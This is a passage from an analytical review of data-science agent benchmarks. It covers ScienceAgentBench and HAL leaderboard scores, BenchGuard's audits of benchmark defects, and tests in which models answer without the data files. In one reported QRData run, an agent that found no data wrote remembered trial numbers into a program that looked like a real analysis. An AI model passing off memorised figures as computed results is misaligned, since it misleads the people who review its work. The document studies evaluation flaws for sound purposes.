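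Both defences have large gaps. A program can read the supplied files correctly and then reproduce memorised modelling code, which five missing points won't affect. Chen and colleagues also left some datasets whole for reasons such as avoiding holes in a map. The dummy labels protect only the tasks that involve building a model, and even for those the true labels are still public. An agent with web access could download the original ClinTox data and look up each test drug by its structure, however the benchmark splits the drugs. One of the scaffolds in the paper includes a web browser.

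The defences also do not cover the benchmark's own publications. The project page includes four reference programs in full, and the paper includes the one for the COVID-19 task, so a model trained after these were published may have seen the exact solutions to at least five of the 102 tasks.

### Results from 2024

Chen and colleagues compared three ways of using a model. In direct prompting, the model writes the program once and never runs it. In self-debug, the software runs the program and returns any error message, but not the score, and the model revises its code. OpenHands CodeAct, a general scaffold for software work, gives the model a Python interpreter, a command line and a web browser.

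They tested five models this way. They also tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, but it did not work with OpenHands at the time. The table leaves out three open-weight models, which did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every setting. The single-attempt figures are averages of three runs, and the costs are for the selected best runs without expert knowledge.

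| Model and scaffold | One attempt | Best of three | Best of three, with expert knowledge | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct prompting | 7.5% | 11.8% | 10.8% | $0.011 |
| GPT-4o, OpenHands | 13.1% | 19.6% | 27.5% | $0.803 |
| GPT-4o, self-debug | 14.7% | 22.6% | 23.5% | $0.047 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct prompting | 11.8% | 17.7% | 21.6% | $0.017 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenHands | 14.1% | 21.6% | 24.5% | $0.958 |
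| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-debug | 22.9% | 32.4% | 34.3% | $0.057 |
| o1-preview, direct prompting | 23.9% | 34.3% | 31.4% | $0.221 |
| o1-preview, self-debug | 27.1% | 42.2% | 41.2% | $0.636 |

The headline scores count the best of three attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.4% of tasks without expert knowledge and 34.3% with it, while o1-preview solved 42.2% at about 11 times the cost. If Claude had had the same 22.9% chance of solving each task on every independent attempt, it would have solved 54% of them within three attempts. It solved only 32.4%, so it mostly failed the same tasks each time. Of the tasks Claude solved with expert knowledge, more than three-quarters had reference programs shorter than the average.

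With self-debug, which let Claude run its code, its single-attempt success rate was nearly twice its rate with direct prompting. OpenHands gave Claude more tools, but it solved fewer tasks there than with self-debug, at 17 times the cost. The main reason was trouble with the scaffold's special commands for editing files. Claude struggled with them in 23 of 50 sampled failed runs, sometimes repeating the same failed edit. GPT-4o handled the tools better, and its best results with expert knowledge came in OpenHands.

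The agents also had trouble installing software. Chen and colleagues sampled failures from each of these two scaffolds, and about a fifth of each sample were configuration errors. When a specialised library wouldn't install, the agents tended to switch to a simpler method, such as a random forest instead of a neural network. A scientist might install the library in advance, so these failures reflect the test's rules as well as the model's ability.

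Expert knowledge had a mixed effect. The rise from 32.4% to 34.3% is only two tasks. Claude's single-attempt average in self-debug rose by more, from 22.9% to 27.8%, but GPT-4o's hardly moved, and o1-preview's fell from 23.9% to 18.3% with direct prompting. Most agents also wrote fewer programs that ran. The experts recommended specialised tools, and the models often called functions that don't exist in those tools. Chen and colleagues argue that a broken program with the right method can be more useful than a working program with the wrong one. That seems reasonable for a scientist who will read and repair the code, but not for one who wants to hand the task over.

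### Princeton's leaderboard

The most systematic later scores come from Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many models on several benchmarks with the same software. For ScienceAgentBench, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 19 evaluations, some with self-debug and some with HAL's Generalist Agent, a scaffold meant to work on any benchmark. According to the leaderboard's web page, each entry is a single run. The costs below are for all 102 tasks, and "high", "medium" and "low" are settings for how much the model reasons.

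| Model (release) | Self-debug | Cost | Generalist Agent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium (April 2025) | 33.33% | $11.69 | 9.80% | $31.08 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high (February 2025) | 30.39% | $11.74 | 17.65% | $48.28 |
| GPT-5, medium (August 2025) | 30.39% | $18.26 | | |
| o4-mini, low (April 2025) | 27.45% | $3.95 | 19.61% | $77.32 |
| o4-mini, high (April 2025) | 27.45% | $11.18 | 21.57% | $76.30 |
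| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 27.45% | $33.37 | | |
| Claude Opus 4.1, high (August 2025) | 26.47% | $33.75 | | |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 24.51% | $7.42 | 6.86% | $68.95 |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 23.53% | $18.24 | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 22.55% | $7.12 | 10.78% | $41.22 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 15.69% | $2.09 | 0.98% | $55.73 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) | 12.75% | $0.19 | | |

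On a single attempt, GPT-5 scored 30.39% in 2025, slightly above o1-preview's average of 27.1% in 2024. o3 also scored higher than o1-preview. The 42.2% reported for o1-preview is the best of three attempts, so it isn't comparable with GPT-5's score. Two teams ran the tests separately, and differences in reasoning settings, installed packages or scaffold versions could have shifted the scores by a few points in either direction.

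The order at the top means little. The top model, o3, solved 34 tasks (33.33%), and the two models behind it solved 31 each (30.39%). This gap could not be statistically significant even if o3 solved every task that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved and three more, which is the case most favourable to finding a difference. If either model were equally likely to be the one that solved each of those three tasks, the same model would solve all three a quarter of the time.

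The difference between scaffolds is much larger. All seven model settings that HAL ran in both scaffolds scored lower and cost more with the Generalist Agent. The ranking also changes, with o3 falling from first with self-debug to fifth of seven with the Generalist Agent. Some of this may be a real effect of the scaffold, as with Claude and the editing commands in OpenHands, and some could come from faults in the test software. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examines HAL's results on TAU-bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark on which the Generalist Agent trailed a purpose-built scaffold by 13 points. It identifies three errors in HAL's pipeline, which HAL's maintainers have reproduced. That audit covers a different benchmark, but o3's drop of more than 23 points deserves a similar check before anyone draws conclusions about general-purpose scaffolds.

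HAL's list ends with models from August 2025, so it is a poor guide to what late-2026 models can do. Some newer research on the benchmark uses even older models. In *SciNav* (2026), a new scaffold for scientific coding averages 16.1% with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, against 14.7% for self-debug. The difference is about one and a half tasks, less than half the 3.2-point standard deviation that Chen and colleagues found between self-debug runs with the same model. GenoMAS uses a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only on the bioinformatics tasks, where a single task is worth 3.7 points. Newer scores may also refer to the corrected version of the benchmark that *D3-Gym* (2026) introduced, which often changes a frontier model's result by one or two tasks.

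### What the instruction has already settled

Chen and colleagues report that practical constraints shaped the benchmark. They found other suitable studies with code in R, Stata or Matlab, but their annotators knew Python, so every reference program is in Python. They kept only programs that finish within ten minutes, which leaves few tasks with large datasets or complex methods. They chose the four disciplines partly because open data were plentiful and experts were easy to reach. The benchmark tests only whether agents can write code, and they recommend separate tests for reviewing literature, suggesting ideas and planning experiments.

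The format also removes decisions from the data analysis itself. In one geography task, the agent must calculate what percentage of the land within 5.5 kilometres of a road in the Brazilian state of Rondônia has lost its forest. The agent doesn't have to decide whether roads are worth studying, find the maps, choose the distance or ask whether the data can answer the question. The instruction even gives the title of the answer column. The agent still has to combine several map layers correctly, which is harder than filling a gap in a DS-1000 script.

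The success criteria also treat the published result as correct. Chen and colleagues argue that this is justified because the programs come from peer-reviewed work and experts have checked them. There may be no better standard for many of the tasks. But as in DSCodeBench, an agent could fail for correcting a mistake in the original work. In the Rondônia task, using a different distance from the road might change the percentage substantially. A researcher writing about roads and deforestation would want to know that, but the file has room for only one number.

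## Errors found in ScienceAgentBench and BixBench

Despite the expert review and the reruns, at least 12 of ScienceAgentBench's 102 tasks contained errors. BenchGuard, software that uses language models to look for faults in benchmarks, found them. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how BenchGuard works and what it found in ScienceAgentBench and in 50 questions from BixBench, which tests agents on analyzing biological data.

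Tu and colleagues think reviewers miss such errors because of "solution fixation", in which someone who has written a solution sees its choices as obvious and leaves them out of the instruction. A reviewer who reads the instruction and the program separately may find nothing wrong with either, because the error is a mismatch between them.

### How BenchGuard checks a task

BenchGuard shows a model the instruction, the reference solution, the grader and the environment settings together. The prompt asks the model to work through six steps. The model determines what output the task requires, traces the reference solution line by line, and traces the grader the same way. It then looks for gaps or contradictions in the instruction, checks for problems in the environment, and merges findings that a single repair would fix. BenchGuard also runs some simple checks without a language model.

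Each finding cites the lines it concerns and has a severity level and a confidence between 0 and 1. BenchGuard drops findings with a confidence below 0.3. The confidence is the model's own uncalibrated estimate, so findings marked 0.9 may not be right 90% of the time, and a person has to check them.

| Class of defect | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Wrong method, data or output format | A BixBench reference treats the gene FAM138A as protein-coding, which it is not |
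| Grader | It checks for something the instruction didn't ask for, or rejects valid answers | It looks for drug names in a list of chemical structures |
| Instruction | Missing, contradictory or impossible requirements | It names the wrong data file |
| Environment | Missing software, wrong folder paths, too little time or memory | A program contains a folder path that doesn't exist in the test environment |

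### Twelve confirmed defects in ScienceAgentBench

One task uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The instruction names `ecg_1000hz.csv` as the file to analyse, but the reference program reads `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. Tu and colleagues rate this defect as critical. An agent that inspected the folder might guess which file was meant, but if it took the sampling rate from the file name in the instruction, it would assume 1,000 readings a second instead of 100 and calculate every duration as a tenth of its true length.

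In another task, the agent must rank drugs and save the list "with one SMILES per line". The grader searches those lines for names such as "Foscarnet", but the SMILES for foscarnet is a string like `OC(=O)P(=O)(O)O`, which doesn't contain the name. An agent that follows the instruction therefore fails even if its ranking is perfect, while one that writes names instead can pass. Foscarnet is an antiviral, so this is probably the COVID-19 ranking described earlier.

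Tu and colleagues attribute seven of the 12 defects to the instruction, four to the reference solution and one, the drug list, to the grader. The instruction faults include a wrong path for saving the output and a requirement that no agent could meet. One of the faulty reference solutions gives a wrong deforestation rate, apparently in the Rondônia task. In another task, Pearson's r is confused with R². The two differ even in the simplest case, where R² is the square of r, so a correct 0.8 would become 0.64.

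The benchmark's authors confirmed all 12 defects. Claude Opus 4.6 identified ten exactly, and four other models identified seven each. Together the five models found 11, or all 12 when they could also read a program that an agent had written for the task. A single model can therefore miss a good deal of what others find. The list of 12 came from the audit itself and leaves out any defect that every model overlooked, so these figures don't measure what share of all defects BenchGuard catches. Running all five models on the 102 tasks cost $22.72.

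### The revised questions in BixBench-Verified-50

A fairer test needs a list of defects from another source. *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) describes one produced by Phylo, a company that makes an agent for biologists. Phylo found that agents scored worse on BixBench than its users' experience suggested, and it looked into the failures. It then reviewed a sample of questions with several domain experts, removing some and repairing others. The resulting benchmark, BixBench-Verified-50, has 50 questions, 17 of which have new wording, a new answer or both. Tu and colleagues split these changes into 24 issues. In 21 of them the question was incomplete or ambiguous, and in three the reference answer was wrong.

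A missing detail is a defect only if an expert couldn't be expected to work it out. One question compares gene activity in patients with a disease linked to the gene ASXL1 and in healthy controls. The reference program also adjusts for sex, which can change which genes are found to differ, but the question doesn't mention this adjustment. A careful analyst might make it unprompted. Another reference program reduces the data to 100 principal components (combined variables that summarise many others), and few analysts would guess that number. Phylo deliberately left some gaps where it thought a competent expert could fill them. This is reasonable, but it means the count of defects depends partly on Phylo's judgement of what a competent expert could work out.

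Together, BenchGuard's five models matched 20 of the 24 issues exactly, and 23 if partial matches count. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched 13 exactly. A language model judged whether a finding and an issue described the same problem. When two other models were used as judges, the total of 20 fell to 19 and 17. Tu and colleagues checked the exact matches by hand and found no errors. They state that the expert revisions were independent of BenchGuard, although four of the paper's six authors list Phylo as an affiliation.

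The audit of the 50 questions cost $14.38, not including the time people spent reviewing the results. The five models produced 383 findings, of which 272 did not match any of the 24 issues, even partly. Several models often reported the same thing, so there were fewer than 272 distinct complaints. Tu and colleagues sorted the 272 findings in under an hour. They classified 112 as general complaints about grading with no demonstrated harm, 48 as disputes over defensible scientific choices, 44 as requests for information that the test software already supplied, and 44 as minor clarifications. The remaining 24 findings pointed to five questions with contradictions serious enough to change the answer.

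One of the five concerns all the genes whose activity differs significantly in a dataset. The reference program drops two samples, KL3 and WL3, before the analysis, but the question doesn't mention this. An agent that uses all the samples may get a different list of genes and fail. All five models flagged the missing instruction as a severe problem. Phylo's reviewers did not, even though Phylo lists samples removed "based on unstated discretion" among the faults it had found in BixBench. Tu and colleagues call this a strong possible inconsistency, not a confirmed defect, because the program's author may have had a good reason to exclude the samples. The agent still had no way of knowing that reason.

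Another of the five questions has an accepted numerical range with its ends reversed, so no number falls inside the range as written. A third asks about jackdaws, but its reference answer seems to be for the zebra finch.

Scores are much higher on the revised set of 50 questions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 39.5% on the full BixBench with Opus 4.6 and 65.3% on the revised set, the latter consistent with an average over three runs. Phylo takes the rise as confirmation that flaws in the benchmark caused many of the original failures. The repairs probably explain part of the rise, but the 50 questions are also a selected subset, and the 33 that Phylo left unchanged may be easier than the average BixBench question. Testing the same 50 questions with their original wording would separate the two effects. Phylo also has an interest in the result, since its own agent came first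 on both versions.

### An audit of 168 benchmarks

In May 2026 a second team, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, applied the same idea to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. An agent collected the files for each task, and Claude Opus 4.7 inspected the task with command-line tools. Opus had to judge whether most of five hypothetical experienced developers, given only the instruction, could produce work that the tests would accept. An issue counts as major if no amount of expertise would make up for what is missing or wrong, and as minor if an expert could work around it with some effort.

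Opus found major issues in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1%. The rate of major issues ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. DABStep, one of the question sets in DSGym, had major issues in 120 of its 450 tasks.

A model made all these judgements, and the best evidence of their accuracy comes from Terminal-Bench 2, whose maintainers had repaired some tasks without seeing the audit. Wang and colleagues identified 21 issues from those repairs, and their audit had found 14 of them exactly and another three in part. On the 24 BixBench issues, the audit using Opus 4.6 matched 15 exactly, two more than BenchGuard with the same model. Wang and colleagues also reviewed 56 major findings by hand and judged 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct.

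None of these checks fully validates the 25.7% figure. The Terminal-Bench comparison used Opus 4.6 and gave it recordings of agents attempting the tasks, while the 25.7% comes from Opus 4.7 reading only the task files. The hand review used the same method as the audit, but its findings came from only 12 of the 168 benchmarks. If 73% to 91% of major findings were correct across all benchmarks, and each flagged task had one such finding, about 19% to 23% of tasks would have a real major issue, not counting any the audit missed. Some results are also suspiciously high, with major issues reported in 115 of 116 PrefCleanBench tasks and 197 of 200 BenchmarkCards tasks. The agent that collected the files may have misunderstood how those benchmarks work.

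A slower way to test a task is to have other experts solve it. In *Human Verification of SpatialBench*, Narsipur, Hayoun and colleagues gave experts only the prompt and data for each of 159 spatial biology problems. The experts solved 94 in the first round, and different experts solved 21 of the remaining 65 in the second. That left 44 problems unverified, though not all of them are necessarily faulty. The second group also retried ten problems that the first had solved, and solved only eight.

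### Scores on the corrected ScienceAgentBench

ScienceAgentBench-Verified (SAB-Verified) repairs the tasks that BenchGuard had flagged. According to *D3-Gym*, SAB-Verified rewrites the instructions of nine tasks and updates the reference programs or results of three. The ECG instruction now names the right file, and the drug task requires names instead of SMILES. A mismatch can often be fixed by changing either the instruction or the reference solution. For example, Tu and colleagues had attributed the confusion between r and R² to the reference solution, but the repair changed the instruction.

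The table shows success rates on the original and corrected versions. The Qwen3 figures for one attempt are averages of three runs. The first three agents' figures are consistent with a single run each. Their scores on the corrected version predate the updates to its reference programs and results, which typically changed scores by about one task at most. Some Qwen3 models had extra training on successful runs, either their own or those of Qwen3-32B.

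| Model and setting | One attempt: original | Corrected | Best of three: original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, self-debug | 35.3% | 38.2% | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 44.1% | 45.1% | | |
| GPT-5.2, Codex CLI | 43.1% | 45.1% | | |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, untrained | 4.2% | 4.2% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 32B's runs | 7.2% | 7.2% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 4.9% | 5.2% | 6.9% | 7.3% |
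| Qwen3-4B, 32B's runs | 7.2% | 7.2% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, own runs | 6.9% | 6.9% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6.5% | 8.2% | 11.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, 32B's runs | 8.5% | 8.2% | 14.7% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, own runs | 10.1% | 10.8% | 12.8% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 9.1% | 10.3% | 13.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, 32B's runs | 10.5% | 10.5% | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, own runs | 13.1% | 14.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
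| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 14.7% | 15.0% | 19.6% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, own runs | 18.9% | 19.3% | 27.4% | 28.4% |

The three stronger agents gained three, one and two tasks. These gains could be chance, since Chen and colleagues found a standard deviation of 3.2 points between runs of the same model. Even on the original version, Claude Code and Codex CLI scored about ten points above the best entry on Princeton's leaderboard, so newer models and scaffolds have affected scores far more than the corrections have.

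Some of the Qwen3 gains may only reflect a smaller task count. The best-of-three score for the untrained Qwen3-32B rose from 19.6% to 20.0%. The first figure matches 20 of 102 tasks, but no whole number of tasks out of 102 gives 20.0%. The second figure matches 20 of 100, so two tasks may have been left out of the second count. The corrected scores of the untrained 4B, 8B and 14B models also fit totals of fewer than 102 tasks.

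Success rates fell for only one model, the 8B model trained on Qwen3-32B's runs. Its average for one attempt fell from 8.5% to 8.2%, or one fewer success over three runs, and its best-of-three score fell by one task. The share of programs that ran and saved a file fell for more models, including Codex CLI, where it went from 89.2% to 87.3%. This share also fell for the 8B model trained on its own runs, which Tu and colleagues interpret as a sign that the original benchmark had given that model too much credit. Chance variation between runs seems at least as likely an explanation, since the fall amounts to two tasks.

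### Defects that lower scores and defects that raise them

A benchmark can contain many errors and still produce nearly the right average. Suppose an agent does a share p of the tasks correctly, the grader rejects a share a of correct outputs, and it accepts a share b of wrong ones. Then

measured success rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

With a = 5% and b = 4%, an agent that truly succeeds on 44% of tasks also scores 44%, because the two kinds of error cancel out. An agent that succeeds on 90% scores 85.9%, and one that succeeds on 10% scores 13.1%, so the measured gap between them is about 73 points instead of 80.

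The reversed range in BixBench can only lower scores, but other errors can raise them. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* (ddkang) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of TAU-bench's airline tasks. A wrong reference value can lower or raise scores. In the deforestation task, an agent that calculated the correct rate would fail, and one that repeated the reference program's mistake would pass. If that mistake was already in the published code, a model that had memorised the code would have an advantage over one that worked out the answer.

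Errors that raise scores are harder to find because people usually investigate failures. Phylo began with questions that agents had got wrong. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) did the same for a benchmark in which agents build data tables. They examined 81 failed tasks and found at least one benchmark error in 82.7% of them, although these errors explained only a third of the 660 mismatched columns. After they corrected the grader and removed 30 unreliable columns, the score for the same agent and model rose from 22.66% to 32.51%. They did not examine the columns that had passed, so they could find correct work that the grader had rejected but not wrong work that it had accepted. BenchGuard can find both kinds of error because it checks every task, including those that agents passed.

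## Questions about data files that can be answered without the files

A benchmark question doesn't test data analysis if some agents can answer it without opening the data, even if its reference answer is correct and its grader is reliable. In January 2026, Nie and colleagues measured how common this is by running models on three benchmarks without the data files that normally come with the questions. On two of them, the models seem to have kept more than half of their accuracy.

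### QRData, DAEval, DABStep and DiscoveryBench

*Are LLMs Capable of Data-based Statistical and Causal Reasoning?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced QRData, a set of 411 questions about 195 data sheets. The questions come from two textbooks, an online course on causal inference, and five datasets from academic papers. Of these questions, 248 are multiple-choice and 163 require a numerical answer. One numerical question uses data from a study in which specialist doctors visited premature infants at home. For each infant, the table records whether the infant had the visits, a later cognitive test score, and 25 other measurements of the child and mother. The agent must estimate the average effect of the visits on the score. The reference answer is 4.02, and the grader accepts anything within 3% of it because different sound methods give slightly different estimates.

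DAEval has 257 public questions about 52 tables from GitHub. In *InfiAgent-DABench*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write the questions, along with constraints on the method and a fixed answer format, so that a program can grade answers by exact match. The reference answers came from OpenAI's own data-analysis tool. Hu and colleagues kept an answer only if the tool gave it all three times, and experts then removed the 15% of samples that failed their checks. Requiring three matching answers probably made the set easier for language models, because it excluded questions the tool answered inconsistently.

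One DAEval question gives the agent a table of ship passengers and asks it to delete every passenger without a cabin number, fill in missing ages with the median, and report the remaining row count and the median. Qwen3-Coder answered 204 rows and a median of 28. The reference answer is 204 and 36 because it takes the median after the deletion. Nie and colleagues count this as a failure to follow instructions, but the wording is "the median age of all passengers", which fits the agent's reading at least as well as the reference's.

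*DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the payments company Adyen, has 450 tasks adapted from questions that the company's analysts had worked on. The agent gets more than 100,000 anonymised payments, a file of fee rules, and a manual that explains the terms. An easy task might be to find which card scheme had the highest average fraud rate in 2023. A hard one might be to work out how a merchant's fees would change if the merchant moved to another business category, which means combining the payments, the fee rules and the manual. The grader ignores formatting such as currency signs and allows tiny rounding differences. Most of the answers are secret, so teams submit their own to an online leaderboard. The 378 hard tasks are variants of only 23 core questions, with different months, merchants or thresholds.

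*DiscoveryBench* (Majumder, Surana and colleagues, 2025) contains 264 tasks collected from more than 20 published papers and another 903 generated by language models. Each answer is a finding stated in words. For example, one task asks how urban land use affected the invasion of different types of introduced plants in Catalonia, and the expected answer is that it favoured plants introduced through farming and forestry over those introduced through gardening.

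GPT-4 does the grading. It splits the agent's finding and the reference into a context (such as urban land), a set of variables, and the relationship between them. The score is a product:

score = context × variables × relationship.

The context mark is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The variables mark is an F1 score, which measures the overlap between two sets. The relationship mark is 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for a correct but broader statement, and 0 otherwise. An agent that gets the context and the relationship right but names only one of two variables has an F1 of 0.67 and scores 67%. If it gets the context wrong, it scores zero regardless of its other marks.

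### The same questions with the files withheld

Nie and colleagues tested five leading models without the files. Average accuracy fell by 86.8% on DAEval, 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 40.5% on QRData. These are probably relative falls, because DiscoveryBench scores tend to be too low to fall by 44 percentage points. GPT-5, for example, scored 30.5% on it in AstaBench. If so, an agent that answers 60% of QRData questions correctly with the files would still answer about 36% correctly without them.

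DAEval does much better than the other two, most likely because so many of its answers are exact numbers. The experiment didn't include DABStep, whose hard tasks require exact results from a company's own payment records. Those results should be difficult to produce without the files, although a model could guess among a few card schemes on an easy task.

The DiscoveryBench result contradicts Majumder and colleagues' argument that an agent is very unlikely to reach one of their reference findings by chance because the findings are so specific. They ran a baseline in which the model saw only the goal and a description of the dataset. GPT-4o scored 0 out of 100, but it had refused to guess, so its score doesn't show whether guessing works. Llama 3 did guess, and it scored 11.5 without the data and between 11.6 and 18.9 with it, depending on the scaffold.

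Some of the benchmarks' own examples suggest that guessing can earn marks. In one task, the agent must say how the rate at which animals evolve longer bodies relates to the rate at which new species form. The reference answer is that the two have no significant relationship. An agent with the data ran too simple a regression, reported a positive relationship and scored zero. There were only three plausible answers, and a model that guessed "no relationship" without the data should have received full marks. In another task, the agent had to identify the most common format for documenting requirements in machine-learning projects. It answered "notebooks" and got half marks because it left out the percentage. Someone who has worked on such projects might well give the same answer without the survey data.

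Liu and colleagues found something similar on QRData two years before the DSGym experiment. On multiple-choice questions about cause and effect, GPT-4 got 50.7% right with the data and 60.0% without it. Gemini Pro also did slightly better without the data (48.8% against 45.4%), while GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse (25.3% against 35.1%). The percentages are consistent with about 205 questions, half the benchmark. GPT-4 would then have answered 19 more questions correctly without the data, a difference close to the largest that chance could plausibly produce.

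In one of these questions, the agent must decide whether a nerve-root problem on the right side of the lower spine causes one higher up on the left, is caused by it, or neither. Without the data, GPT-4 reasoned that the problems are on different sides and at different levels, and correctly chose "neither". With the data, it calculated how often patients with one problem also had the other, and mistook the correlation for a cause. Liu and colleagues conclude that models have causal knowledge but struggle to combine it with data. That seems right, but it also means GPT-4 would have scored higher on these questions by ignoring the files.

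### Memory, domain knowledge and guessing

A model can answer a question without the data file because it memorized the answer in training, has learned enough about the subject, or guesses well. Each cause needs a different remedy, and all three can apply to the same question.

One QRData question comes with a file called `migraine.csv`. The agent must say which group had a higher percentage of patients free of pain 24 hours after acupuncture. In the run that Nie and colleagues describe, the agent recognised the question as a standard textbook example of a randomised trial. It searched the folder for data, found none, and wrote from memory that 10 of 43 patients became pain-free after real acupuncture and 2 of 46 after sham acupuncture. It put those numbers into a short program that would look like an ordinary comparison of two percentages to someone skimming the code. The program returned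 23.26% and 4.35%, and the agent correctly answered "treatment group".

The remembered patient counts are strong evidence of contamination in this run. But a model that had never seen the trial could also have answered correctly, since guessing between the two groups would be right half the time. A model that knows a little about medicine could do better, because a trial is more likely to end up in a textbook if the treatment worked.

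Another QRData question is whether the variable `smoke` in a data file is numerical or categorical. The agent reasoned that a column with that name usually separates smokers from non-smokers, and it answered "categorical". A human analyst would probably assume the same from domain knowledge, but would also open the file, because the column could instead contain the number of cigarettes smoked per day.

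Liu and colleagues had tested QRData for memorisation with a method called Min-K% Prob, which examines the words in a text that a model rates least likely. If the model gives even those words fairly high probabilities, the text was probably in its training data. They concluded that QRData was unlikely to be in the training data of the GPT models or Llama 2. This is compatible with the acupuncture case, because a model can be trained on a textbook's account of a trial without being trained on QRData's question about it. The 2026 experiment also used newer models.

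How much could guessing explain on its own? Liu and colleagues calculated that random choice gets 38.1% of the multiple-choice questions right, since most have two or three options. If it gets none of the numerical questions right, its overall rate on QRData is

(248 × 0.381 + 163 × 0) / 411 ≈ 0.23.

The agent that scores 60% with the files and 36% without them could therefore owe up to 23 of those 36 points to luck, which leaves about 13 for memory and domain knowledge. With the files, it scores 37 points above the guessing rate, so it keeps about a third of its advantage over guessing without them. That is still a serious flaw in a test of data analysis, but a smaller one than it appears from the 40.5% figure.

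Guessing is a much weaker explanation on DAEval, where an agent without the files usually has to produce exact numbers. Memory is likelier. The passenger table in the cabin question appears to be the Titanic list, one of the most widely used teaching datasets, and its median age may well appear many times in a model's training data.

### Dropping questions that three of five models solve blind

Nie and colleagues cleaned the existing question sets in two stages. They first checked every question by hand and removed or repaired the faulty ones. In one QRData question, for instance, options A and B were both "L tibia pain causes L tibia pain". They then gave the remaining questions to the five models without the files and dropped any that at least three answered correctly. The published totals and scores imply that the two stages cut QRData from 411 questions to 251 and DAEval from 257 to 181.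 All 450 DABStep tasks remain.

On QRData, the blind filter lowered the accuracy of every model that Nie and colleagues compared, by up to about 21% in relative terms, which would take a model from 50% to 39.5%. Small open-weight models lost the most. Nie and colleagues interpret the drops as evidence that models had relied on shortcuts, but some of the loss occurs because the filter also removes easy questions. An agent that opened the file, looked at the `smoke` column and answered correctly would lose that point too.

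The rule also removes some good questions and keeps some bad ones. If a question has three options and five models guess independently because none can answer it without the data, there is a 21% chance that at least three will be right and the filter will discard a good question. With two options, the chance is 50%. In practice, the guesses aren't independent. The models were trained on many of the same texts and may all favour "treatment group", so they will tend to be right or wrong together.

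The filter also keeps questions whose answers only one or two of the five models have memorised. Those models can answer them without the data files, so their scores on the filtered set are still too high.

The filter will also go out of date, because it depends on what five models could answer without the files when Nie and colleagues ran it. Later models may have been trained on more of the source material, including the filtered questions themselves. Running each new model with and without the files and publishing both scores would be more durable. The runs without files take little compute because there is no data to process, and the gap between the two scores would show how much a model's performance depends on the files even after the filter is outdated.

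### DSBio: 90 questions from biology papers

Besides prediction contests and a training set, DSGym added 90 questions in bioinformatics, the computational analysis of biological data. Nie and colleagues say they chose eight papers for this set, called DSBio, but their list of sources has only seven, which account for all 90 questions. Most of the questions concern single-cell data, and the rest concern genetics or gene activity mapped across a slice of tissue. Some require reproducing a finding from the source paper, while others come from new analyses that experts did on the same data.

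One question gives the agent data on endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. The agent must take the 500 most variable genes, calculate the correlation between every pair, cluster the genes at a specified cut-off, and report how many are in the largest cluster. The answer is 19, which would be very hard to guess. Other questions are easier to guess. One asks for a fraction and offers 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% as options. Another asks which cell type best matches the largest cluster in a sample of the aorta. The answer is smooth muscle, which makes up much of the aorta's wall, so a biologist might get it right without the data. Nie and colleagues describe the blind filter as a step for existing benchmarks, not for DSBio.

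The table shows their results, as percentages, for models from 2024 and 2025. The figures seem to come from one attempt per question. The QRData and DAEval results are for the cleaned versions.

| Model (version) | QRData | DAEval | DABStep, easy | DABStep, hard | DSBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | 63.7 | 92.8 | 77.8 | 28.8 | 43.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 61.4 | 91.7 | 83.3 | 37.0 | 42.2 |
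| DeepSeek-V3.1 (August 2025) | 57.4 | 82.3 | 76.4 | 22.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning (November 2025) | 60.2 | 89.5 | 73.6 | 13.2 | 38.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 59.1 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 31.8 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 60.2 | 92.3 | 73.6 | 7.4 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning (August 2025) | 61.8 | 89.5 | 75.0 | 28.3 | 32.2 |

DAEval was already saturated, with GPT-4o one question behind the leader. DSBio leaves more room for improvement, but the best score, Kimi K2's 43.3%, has a 95% interval of about 33% to 54% and is only one question ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of these models are now well behind the best current models, so 43.3% is a poor guide to what agents could do on DSBio in late 2026.

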